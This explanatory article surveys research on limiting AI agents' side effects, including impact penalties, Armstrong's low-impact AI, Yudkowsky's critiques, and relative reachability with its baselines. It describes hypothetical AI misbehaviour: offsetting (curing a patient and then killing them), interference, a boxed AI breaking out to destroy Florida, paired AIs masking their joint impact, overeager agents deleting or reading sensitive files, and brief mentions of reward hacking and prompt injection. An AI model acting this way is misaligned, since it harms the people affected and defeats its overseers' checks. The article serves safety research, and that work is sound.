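# Limiting an AI agent's side effects with impact measures and restricted scopes

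## What a side effect is and how it can be limited

In AI research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. The usual example is a robot that carries boxes across a room and is rewarded only for delivering them. The robot takes the shortest path, breaks a vase standing in the way and delivers the box on time. This happens without any malfunction or tampering, and the broken vase does not reduce the robot's reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) opens its discussion of side effects with such a robot and a vase of water.

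The definition depends on the word "required". The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, contrasted the vase with the eggs that a cooking robot breaks to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the vase counts as a side effect, because the carrier could have walked round it, whereas the cook has to break the eggs. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, used a broader definition, counting any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones. Under their definition, splashing pedestrians is a side effect of a self-driving car's trip even when every road to the destination has puddles. The narrower definition is more useful here because a penalty or a rule can steer an agent away from an effect without stopping the job only where there is another way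 to do the job.

For years, researchers studied side effects in simulated grids, where a vase that an agent might break was just a square. Software agents now edit files, run commands and send messages for their users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) links rising autonomy to more chances for an agent to go beyond the request, with wider effects that are harder to undo. The literature offers two ways to limit such effects. One is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world; the designer subtracts the score from the agent's reward. The other is a scope, the set of actions and resources that a task explicitly or implicitly authorises. A scope usually comes with approval gates, points at which an action waits until a person or an automated checker allows it.

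### States, rewards and Q-values

Impact measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, which here consists of where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a_t, such as moving forward. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The designer assigns a numerical reward r(s, a) to taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an action called the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

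The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes this action now and acts optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ open to the agent there.

Suppose delivery earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The direct route takes three actions, the last of which delivers the box, and the detour takes five. The first step of the direct route then has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81, and the first step of the detour has a Q-value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The vase is part of the state, but no reward depends on it, so it doesn't affect either Q-value. The robot takes the direct route because it is two steps shorter.

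### Why the list stays incomplete

Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase addresses only one possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and that nobody can be sure of having named every possible disruption. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the robot no reason to protect the rest. They compared this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in knowledge representation, where a description of an action must somehow convey everything the action leaves unchanged.

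For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea got caught in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this fault was discovered only after the product was deployed in Asia. The designers had not thought of people sleeping on the floor, so they could hardly have tested for it. Users also object to different side effects, so a list that satisfies one household will have gaps for another.

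*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which a small omission from a robot's reward can do large damage. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are feasible, and increasing any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. The robot's reward refers to only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. If the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute its reward does count.

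Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, no attribute is assumed to fall below zero, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best possible state gives every attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so the total drops to 14.1. A weak optimiser would have stopped before reaching that point, leaving some of the diversity and well-being intact.

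A further theorem shows that optimising any such incomplete reward eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction ends somewhere impossible or bad. The result depends heavily on scarcity. In the model, taking from any attribute always frees room for any other, whereas a real robot gains nothing from most of the objects in a house. It breaks the vase in its way and leaves the one in the cupboard alone. A stronger optimiser finds more objects from which it can gain something.

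The philosopher's objection to this model is that a reward may mention everything and still be too crude, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which cites a 2026 review by Neth. The paper's own results cover such cases. In one, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic set of values can meet this guarantee as soon as β allows disagreement about a single state. The paper's example is a railway junction with four settings. The agent agrees with its operators about three but rates the fourth, a crash, at 1.0, while they rate it at 0. With enough optimising power, it ends up at the crash. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible but doesn't give the probability that training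 would produce one. It is still a reason to doubt that a nearly complete list is nearly as good as a complete one.

### A price on change, or a boundary

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a solution within their model. If the robot keeps every attribute left out of the reward at its starting value, a suitably chosen reward on the other attributes rises and falls exactly with true utility. They acknowledge that this requires the robot to leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged. Impact measures and restricted scopes are two ways to approximate this without a full list of those things.

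An impact measure puts a price on change. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at every step

r(s_t, a_t) − λ · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares with the actual one, such as the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and the penalty weight λ sets how heavily that distance counts. In the robot example, d could be 1 for a broken vase and 0 for anything else, with the penalty applied once, on the first step. With λ at 0.2, the direct route has a value of 0.61, so the robot takes the detour, which has a value of 0.66. With λ at 0.1, the direct route's value rises to 0.71 and the robot breaks the vase. A cook that gets a reward of 1 per omelette will still break two eggs at a penalty of 0.2 each, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would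 have forbidden. With λ at 1, the penalty for two eggs exceeds the reward, so the cook makes nothing.

The designer now needs a baseline, a way to compare states, and a weight instead of a list of vases. To set the baseline, the designer must predict how the world would have gone without the agent, and "doing nothing" is hard to define outside a toy world, since a robot that lets go of a heavy box is not being passive. In *Impact Regularization*, Turner and Multicore name two main approaches to comparing states. Relative reachability penalises the loss of states the agent could have reached, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Neither avoids human preferences altogether. Krakovna said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a useful measure with no information about what people value is probably impossible. She recalled Stuart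 Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to someone.

A scope puts a boundary around the task and lets the agent work freely inside it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this boundary formally for agents that write and run software. An action is out of scope, or "overeager", if the user's request neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest.

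The two methods catch different side effects. Reading someone's keys changes nothing on the disk, so a penalty on changes to files would miss it, but it is a side effect under the definition by scope. A deviation measure that counts deleted files gives deleting the passwords the same score as deleting the rubbish, unless it has more information about the files. A scope, however, doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the agent may perform any action in A regardless of the consequences.

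A scope also requires somebody to know what the request covers and how far the effects of a permitted action reach. The effects often reach far when the action touches a shared interface, which is a resource or channel that others also rely on, such as a main code branch, a production database or a public website. The AI company Anthropic describes honest mistakes of this sort by its coding agents, which mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for their own. An approval gate can stop such an action if the person or program reviewing it can tell what it will affect. Permission systems for today's agents try to focus this review on the actions that most need it. For instance, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an automated checker that screens tool calls for irreversible, destructive or outward-reaching actions.

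### Other ways to break a vase

A robot with a weak grip may drop a box on the vase, but this is incapacity, which a better grip would fix. Greater skill does not fix a side effect, because a more skilful robot will find the shortcut sooner. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore exclude system failures from their subject. They also exclude deliberate attacks, in which the harm comes from someone else's intention. Attacks on software agents often use prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

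A wrong main goal is a different problem from a side effect. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes, which they call reward hacking. The room stays dirty, whereas after an ordinary side effect the user has what they asked for, but also some damage.

In practice, side effects are hard to separate from other kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, says that an assistant that deletes every file when asked to "clean up my desktop" has a misaligned goal. It puts this in the same group as a model misled by a malicious website, and recommends controlling side effects as a safeguard against execution errors. Krakovna, on AXRP, counted even the best-known story of a wrong goal, the machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, as a side effect of making paperclips. She saw this as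 part of the appeal of limiting impact, because if human values are too complicated to write down, a general preference for low impact might at least rule out the catastrophes. An approval gate also works in much the same way whatever the cause of the failure. Anthropic lists overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model as separate threats, but its defence against all four is to block the action.

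### The problem as posed in 2016

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to move the discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligence and towards questions that people could test on existing systems. Side effects came first on their list of five problems. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, called the five problems "minor issues today".

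They gave two reasons for seeking a general solution. First, knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot's job is to paint or to clean, so what an agent learns about side effects in one task might carry over to others. Second, the present state of a home or an office already reflects what people want, so a random change is more likely to hurt than to help. They admitted that the real aim was to prevent harm to others, since there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

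"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketches several ways to limit side effects. The most direct is to penalise the distance between the present state and the initial one, but an agent penalised this way would also resist changes made by nature or by other people. Comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted had the agent stayed passive avoids this problem, but a distance measure must still be chosen, and under some measures a spinning fan counts as constant change. The paper also considers penalising influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to pour it. The available measure of influence, empowerment, captures how precisely an agent's actions control its future states. However, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, and an agent penalised for empowerment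 might smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. The paper's other suggestions are to learn a penalty from many tasks, to have the agent model the interests of the people around it, and to leave it uncertain about its own reward, with a prior belief that most changes are bad.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers no finished method and reports no experimental results, but it proposes an experiment. The experiment would test whether an agent moving a block among vases in a toy world learns to avoid breaking vases that nobody had told it about. The layout would change in every episode. The paper credits the underlying idea to an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents".

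## The first proposals for a low-impact AI (2012–2017)

Early discussion of low impact concerned machines far more powerful than a robot carrying boxes. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for help with the mathematics of an AI that does a small job and otherwise leaves the world alone. He started with a high-impact AI. If a superintelligent AI set out to cover the universe in smiley faces, its goal would be the most important fact about the future, and the name of the next US president would hardly matter. So if an AI has little impact, we should learn little about the future from knowing that it exists.

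*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) turns this idea into a formula. The paper carries the date 2015 but came out two years later. The AI in it maximises

U = u − λR

Here u is the task reward, R is the impact penalty, and μ is the paper's symbol for the penalty weight λ. The task reward needs an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach with modest effort. In Armstrong's 2012 version, u counts paperclips only up to a thousand, so building a factory the size of a continent would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

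### Comparing the future with and without the AI

The baseline is the world in which the AI is never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The designers can make X almost certain, because the probability of a given future conditional on ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is. The designers also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running, since knowing that would itself make the two futures different.

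Comparing complete worlds would not work. Every complete world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero under X or under ¬X, and everything the AI does looks like a total change. The paper therefore describes the world by a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

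R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

Suppose the only variable is whether the stock exchange closes up or down, and each outcome has a probability of 50% without the AI. An AI that makes a few paperclips doesn't change these probabilities, so R is 0. An AI that seizes the country's factories raises the probability of a fall to 95%, so R is 0.45. If λ is 10, this AI loses 4.5 points, so it would do better to stay idle if the whole task is worth at most 1 point.

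A variable can be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire from a stock exchange, so nobody has to define a stock exchange for the AI. The definition applies even in worlds where the exchange has closed and the wire carries noise. The variables are so numerous and varied that an AI should not be able to gain much power without disturbing some of them, even though they don't stand for things people value.

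### What depends on the variables

Some variables are too close to the AI to be useful. Its own electricity consumption differs between X and ¬X whatever it does, so the designers have to leave that out, though they could include the whole county's consumption. Armstrong also admitted in 2012 that an AI might take over the cosmos while keeping GDP and the number of cat pictures viewed each minute where they would have been. The 2017 paper responds that the penalty only has to stop the AI before it can control all the readings at once. This requires readings from every stage of a plan, because if R depended only on the final values, an AI that took over and then restored them would incur almost no penalty.

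How the differences are combined matters as much as which variables are listed. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low, so any particular combination has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If an AI seizes control of 50 of them and fixes their values, the most likely combinations rise to a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so R, the largest single difference, is less than one in a million billion. The penalty for controlling half the variables is therefore tiny unless λ is enormous, and adding variables makes this problem worse.

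Armstrong and Levinstein accept that softer versions of the formula could work, and the 2012 post had added up the differences over all combinations instead of taking the largest. For the same takeover, the sum nearly reaches its maximum of 2. But the sum is too sensitive in other cases. If the AI shifts each of a million independent variables from 50% to 50.1%, the sum reaches about two thirds of its maximum. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the world and which small shifts to ignore.

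The paper also proposes measures that need no list of physical variables. One uses a large set of utility functions, meant to cover what people might care about, and calculates how much the expected value of any of them changes when one learns that the AI was turned on. Another treats undetectability as a sign of low impact, since a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace presumably changed very little. An ideal observer receives random pieces of data about the world from, for example, fifty years later, and R is the share of the data the observer needs before the evidence favours one answer, AI on or AI off, by ten to one. As written, the formula is backwards because it gives the most conspicuous AI the smallest penalty, and a designer would have to invert R before subtracting it.

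### Hurricanes and sneezes

Small causes can have large, unpredictable effects. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, he or she votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A raw comparison of the two outcomes would count this as high impact, but Armstrong and Levinstein would not, because any number of trifles could have swung the same election.

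Comparing probabilities avoids this. Suppose that a hurricane will strike one of a hundred equally likely towns, and that the AI's activity changes which town it strikes in a way nobody can foresee. Each town's probability is 1% whether the AI is on or off, so R is 0. If the AI instead estimated how far the two actual worlds would differ, it would expect the hurricane to strike a different town in 99 cases out of 100. Armstrong warned against this second method in 2012 and said the AI should estimate each probability before subtracting. If the AI deliberately steers the hurricane into one town, that town's probability rises from 1% to 100%, and R is 0.99.

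In the comments on Armstrong's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that such an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and push the world back onto the path it would have taken anyway. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1, so the designers only need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1. The commenter also said that the penalty is based on the AI's own beliefs, and that in a chaotic system with many random inputs, the movement of a few electrons doesn't noticeably change the odds.

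Yudkowsky answered with a story in which an AI that only answers questions tells its user that a certain computer program halts. The answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that looks most like a hurricane.

The story assumes an AI that can trace a hurricane back to a sneeze, and others in the thread objected that such a forecast becomes exponentially harder with each unknown variable. The reply about beliefs holds against a weaker AI. But Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's difficulty predicting things makes their approach easier, so this protection weakens as the AI gets better at prediction. Even an AI that foresaw the hurricane could stay silent without losing anything. It would answer and then destroy Florida only if the breakout left nearly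 all the measured variables undisturbed, so the problem in the story is partly a bad choice of variables.

Yudkowsky later raised a second worry about counting only foreseeable effects. *Low impact*, a page he wrote for the online reference site Arbital, asks whether releasing poisons would then be acceptable as long as nobody knows who will be hurt. The answer again depends on which variables the measure uses. In a country of ten million, a poison that kills a thousand unknown people raises each person's risk by only 0.01 percentage points, but it adds a thousand to the national death toll. A measure that includes the death toll can detect this harm, whereas one that counts only the largest change in any one person's risk will barely register it.

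### The patient who must still die

Yudkowsky was interested in what he called task-directed AI, a system that carries out limited jobs for its users and has no long-term plans of its own. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of painting all the cars on Earth pink. The hard part is getting the AI to do only that, without using paint made of self-replicating machines or altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. A penalty on impact appealed to Yudkowsky because "big" might be a simpler idea than "bad", and so easier to specify or teach.

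He then showed how the obvious definitions fail. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016, begins with an agent that counts how many things its action disturbs. This works while the agent has a crude model of the world with few connections. Once the agent learns about gravity, it calculates that a person moving a hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared, so every action now disturbs everything. All actions then carry the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects how the agent ranks them. Until that point, the designers would have seen good behaviour in every test.

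The second definition measures how far things move instead of how many move:

impact of action a = Σ ‖x_i^a − x_i^∅‖

The sum runs over all the variables i in the agent's model, and ∅ is the no-op. Chaos is a problem here too, because if the air molecules will all end up somewhere else anyway, the agent may as well put them wherever it likes. Armstrong's comparison of probabilities avoids this problem, because molecules that the agent places on purpose are no longer where they would have been by chance.

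It has no such answer for the cancer patient. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for curing a patient who would otherwise die, and that the only variable is whether the patient is alive. Curing the patient and doing nothing more scores 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Curing the patient and then killing them on the date they were expected to die scores 1, because the patient ends up dead, as they would have without the agent. Doing nothing scores 0. The agent therefore prefers to cure and then kill the patient at any positive λ, and raising λ only lowers the score for leaving the patient alive. This is the first clear statement of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the intended result of its task so that the world looks as if it had never acted. On a larger scale, an AI that cures cancer might keep the planet's death statistics constant.

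Offsetting arises because the baseline is the world without the agent. The patient dies in that world, so keeping the patient alive counts as a deviation. Leaving deaths out of the variables would remove the motive for this murder, but it would also remove the penalty on every other death. Arbital considers exempting whatever follows from the completed task, but finds that this permits too much. An exemption that covers people noticing their pink cars would also cover self-copying machines in the paint. Aiming for the typical consequences of a task fails too, because an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try harder than usual to prevent a leak. Separating welcome consequences from unwelcome ones seems to require the knowledge of human values that a low-impact penalty was supposed to avoid. Later work on relative reachability treated offsetting formally, as a question of which baseline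 to choose.

Yudkowsky also predicted stasis, in which the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on the course it would have taken under the no-op. This is a less convincing objection to the distance formula, because the equipment required would itself move a great deal of matter. A smaller version on Arbital is harder to dismiss. During its first task, the AI quietly sets up a weather-control system so that its actions in the second task no longer disturb the weather and therefore incur a smaller penalty.

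Arbital credits Armstrong with identifying another weakness in the comparison with an AI that never turned on. If two AIs share a job, and each would take over all of it if the other failed, then each correctly predicts that the job would get done without it. Each therefore scores its own impact as close to zero, however much the two change together. Human operators can have the same effect. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the start signal failed, people would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain the AI. They suggest methods for making the AI ignore later attempts, but leave the details to other work.

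### Letting the wanted effects through

An AI that had no effect would be useless. The simplest remedy is to start with a very large λ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. There may be no safe value of λ, because even the news that an AI had done something could spread and affect politics and the economy.

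Their alternative is to specify the desired result and exclude it from the comparison. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would choose one if the AI were off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the AI's owners make an announcement, A, that the advice was good. The penalty then compares P(V_w | X, A) with P(V_w | ¬X, A), so both sides include only worlds in which the advice turned out well. A random choice would have led to the announcement one time in a thousand, so the AI's success resembles luck that could have occurred without it.

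The same step would remove the reason to kill the cured patient. If A is the patient's recovery, the baseline contains only worlds in which the patient recovered unaided, so the patient's death would no longer bring the AI closer to the baseline. This requires that the patient have some chance of recovering without the AI. The formula also does not penalize anything that happens in worlds without the announcement, so the task reward must give the AI nothing to gain in those worlds.

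The paper uses two AIs to get results that luck could not plausibly produce. In its example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, much like the earlier test case of a comet and a laser on the moon in *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013). A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So the designers build two, Alice and Bob, switched on by separate events X and Y. Alice's goal is to give the correct x-coordinate for the laser with low impact, and Bob's is to give the correct y-coordinate. Each AI's score counts only the worlds in which the other is off.

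Alice's score depends only on worlds where Bob is off, even if she is almost certain that he is on. In those worlds the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so the correct x-coordinate is harmless and she gives it. Bob reasons in the same way, so the laser hits the asteroid and neither AI is penalized for the result. The design relies on making an AI indifferent to chosen outcomes, an idea that goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010).

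This works only if the two AIs are independent in several ways. Each needs some chance of being off while the other is on, or there would be no such worlds to count. Neither may find out that the other is running. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to explain away the other's presence, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that the robots' behaviour would then be undefined. The two outputs must also have no joint effect except through the laser. Armstrong and Levinstein claim that the design still rules out harmful effects, such as an AI escaping or hiding something dangerous in its coordinates. This is true of harm that one AI could do alone. But if the deflected asteroid drops debris on a city, neither AI is penalised, because the damage, like the rescue, happens only in worlds where both are on.

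A commenter on *link paper on reduced impact ideas*, a LessWrong post that links to a write-up of these proposals, doubted that the example was needed. The commenter argued that with a full mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe equation solver could calculate the coordinates. Without such a model, the AI would have to work out the physics itself, and a "correct" coordinate might then affect the world in some way nobody intended. The reply was that the asteroid only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can limit their impact. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the method would work in less simple cases. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to extend it by having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds in which the other is off. They found that the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits those worlds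 perfectly, and they knew of no easy way to exclude such rules.

### Specify low impact, or learn it

Yudkowsky thought that an impact measure might be useful even if it could not tell good effects from bad. It could list a plan's largest effects for the operators to check, much like an approval gate. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped Armstrong with the 2012 post, doubted that anyone should write the measure by hand. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, he proposed that the AI learn to predict which changes people would call problematic. An AI that can recognise big changes can use that ability in its predictions. For example, if one big change in a hundred matters, the AI can at least give every big change a 1% chance of mattering.

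Yudkowsky replied that human attention would run out. He imagined ten checkers who can each make four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 checks between them. If the AI notices a catastrophic step but ranks it as the thousandth most worrying item, nobody looks at it, so Christiano's method depends on good rankings. Yudkowsky also feared that a learned concept of impact would fail in some unusual case as soon as the AI had new options. His own method needed a definition of impact that nobody had. The slides for his Stanford talk, *AI Alignment* (2016), list impact penalties among the field's "wide-open problems."

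Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, found very little published work that built on Armstrong's proposal in the first five years after it appeared. His survey of the early literature covered four papers, including Armstrong's own.

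## Relative reachability, a penalty on lost options (2018–2019)

Armstrong and Yudkowsky tested their definitions by imagining what a very capable AI would do with them. In June 2018, a team at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability and tried it on small simulated agents. The measure penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been.

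When Krakovna announced relative reachability, she described it as a combination of two older ideas that each fail alone. The first is to penalise an agent for making the starting state unreachable. This gives the agent a reason to stop people from eating, since nobody can restore an eaten meal. And once its task has required one irreversible act, such as breaking an egg, further irreversible acts add no penalty, which she called the "what the hell effect". The second idea is to penalise distance from the default outcome, which is what would have happened anyway. Distance is the same in both directions, so saving a vase that was about to break is penalised as much as breaking one that was safe. Relative reachability takes reachability from the first idea and the default outcome from the second.

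In a revised version of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues treated the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices. They could then change one at a time and see which caused a given kind of bad behaviour.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s_0. It works well as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise with an environment called Sushi, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, moving one square after every action. The agent only has to reach a goal square. It can walk around the dish or step into the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt, and both routes take the same number of steps. If the diner eats the sushi, the world no longer matches the starting state and the agent is penalized, so the agent has a reason to push the dish off the belt. Preventing a change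 that someone else would have made, in order to avoid a penalty for it, is called interference.

The second baseline is inaction from the start, written s_t^(0), which is the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had taken only no-ops since the beginning. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline was slightly different because their AI was never switched on, whereas here the agent is present but idle. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

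A baseline of inaction from the start leads to offsetting, which is also why the cancer patient in Yudkowsky's example dies. In the Vase environment, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase can count as a deviation at every remaining step. If the penalty is 0.3 points a step and 15 steps are left, the agent loses 4.5 points by leaving the vase safe. It loses nothing by putting the vase back on the belt, because moving takes away no points, the agent has already collected its reward, and the penalty stops once the vase breaks.

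The third baseline, stepwise inaction, comes from the work on attainable utility preservation, a related penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve. This baseline, written s_t^(t−1), is the state that would result if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then taken one no-op. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the rescued vase is now part of the baseline. The penalty counts each change once, at the step where the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. Other people's reactions also become part of the baseline. If the diner changes seats because the robot came too close, the penalty soon stops counting the new seat as a deviation, whereas with inaction from the start as the baseline, it would count the new seat for the rest of the episode.

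### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues base their own deviation measure on the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount for reachability, separate from the discount on rewards. If γ_r is 1, reachability is undiscounted, and R is the probability that the best policy ever gets to y. If γ_r is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The undiscounted version therefore does not penalize a change that the agent can fully reverse, while the discounted version adds a small penalty for the time it would take to reverse it.

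The plainest measure built on this is unreachability, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which asks only how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability compares the two states by everything that can be reached from them:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is the loss in reachability of one state compared with the baseline. If a state has become easier to reach, the maximum sets its term to 0, so the measure counts only losses.

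For example, if a robot can stand on the left or right of a room containing a vase that is either whole or broken, there are four possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four, because it can cross the room and break the vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only the two broken-vase states. The reachability of the other two has dropped from 1 to 0, so the penalty for breaking the vase is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A penalty based on the unreachability of the starting state would be 1, the maximum, for this or any other irreversible change, however small.

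Discounting changes these numbers slightly. Suppose the robot is on the left, crossing the room takes one step, and breaking the vase takes one step from either side. Breaking the vase lowers the reachabilities of the two whole-vase states from 1 and 0.99 to 0, so the penalty is 1.99/4, or about 0.498. Walking to the right and leaving the vase whole, which has no penalty without discounting, now has a penalty of about 0.005 because the states on the left are one step further away.

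Relative reachability compares states one by one so that a new option can't make up for a lost one. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its future that Amodei and colleagues had considered. If an agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase on the belt instead, its empowerment might not change, since it would have as many options as before, but relative reachability would still count the sushi as lost.

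The paper's main objection to unreachability is that it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each vase, but by less each time. With two vases the room has eight states. Breaking one vase leaves four of them reachable and breaking both leaves two, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each further vase halves the fraction of states still reachable, so the total penalty for k vases is 1 − 2^(−k), and the tenth vase adds less than 0.001. The stepwise baseline gives the same penalties, 0.5 for the first vase and under 0.001 for the tenth. A clumsy robot that has already broken nine vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the next one, so relative reachability delays the "what the hell effect" seen with unreachability but doesn't prevent it. A larger λ would help only by making the penalty for the first vase enormous.

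### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so a direct comparison finds no broken vase. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt and breaking, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

Krakovna and colleagues close this gap with inaction rollouts. After each action they take the actual state and the baseline state, run both forward with nothing but no-ops, and compare the two idle futures. In the formula, each reachability R(x; s) gives way to a weighted average over the rollout:

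RV_s(x) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · R(x_k; s)

Here x_k is the state after k no-ops, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights add up to 1, and later moments count for less. Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent sets it on the belt, half of all states need a whole vase, and the agent could still rescue it until the last moment. With γ at 0.99, the future after the break has a weight of 0.99², or about 0.98, so the agent receives a penalty of about 0.49 when it puts the vase down. The original stepwise baseline compared the rollouts at a single later moment, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that moment.

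Rollouts depend on inaction being harmless. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that because the baseline already includes this crash, the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A policy of following the road would be a better baseline, but they don't know how to define one without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues observe that a baseline of inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They also object that the agent's own rollout allows it no further actions, so the penalty for jumping is calculated as if the agent could not prepare to land.

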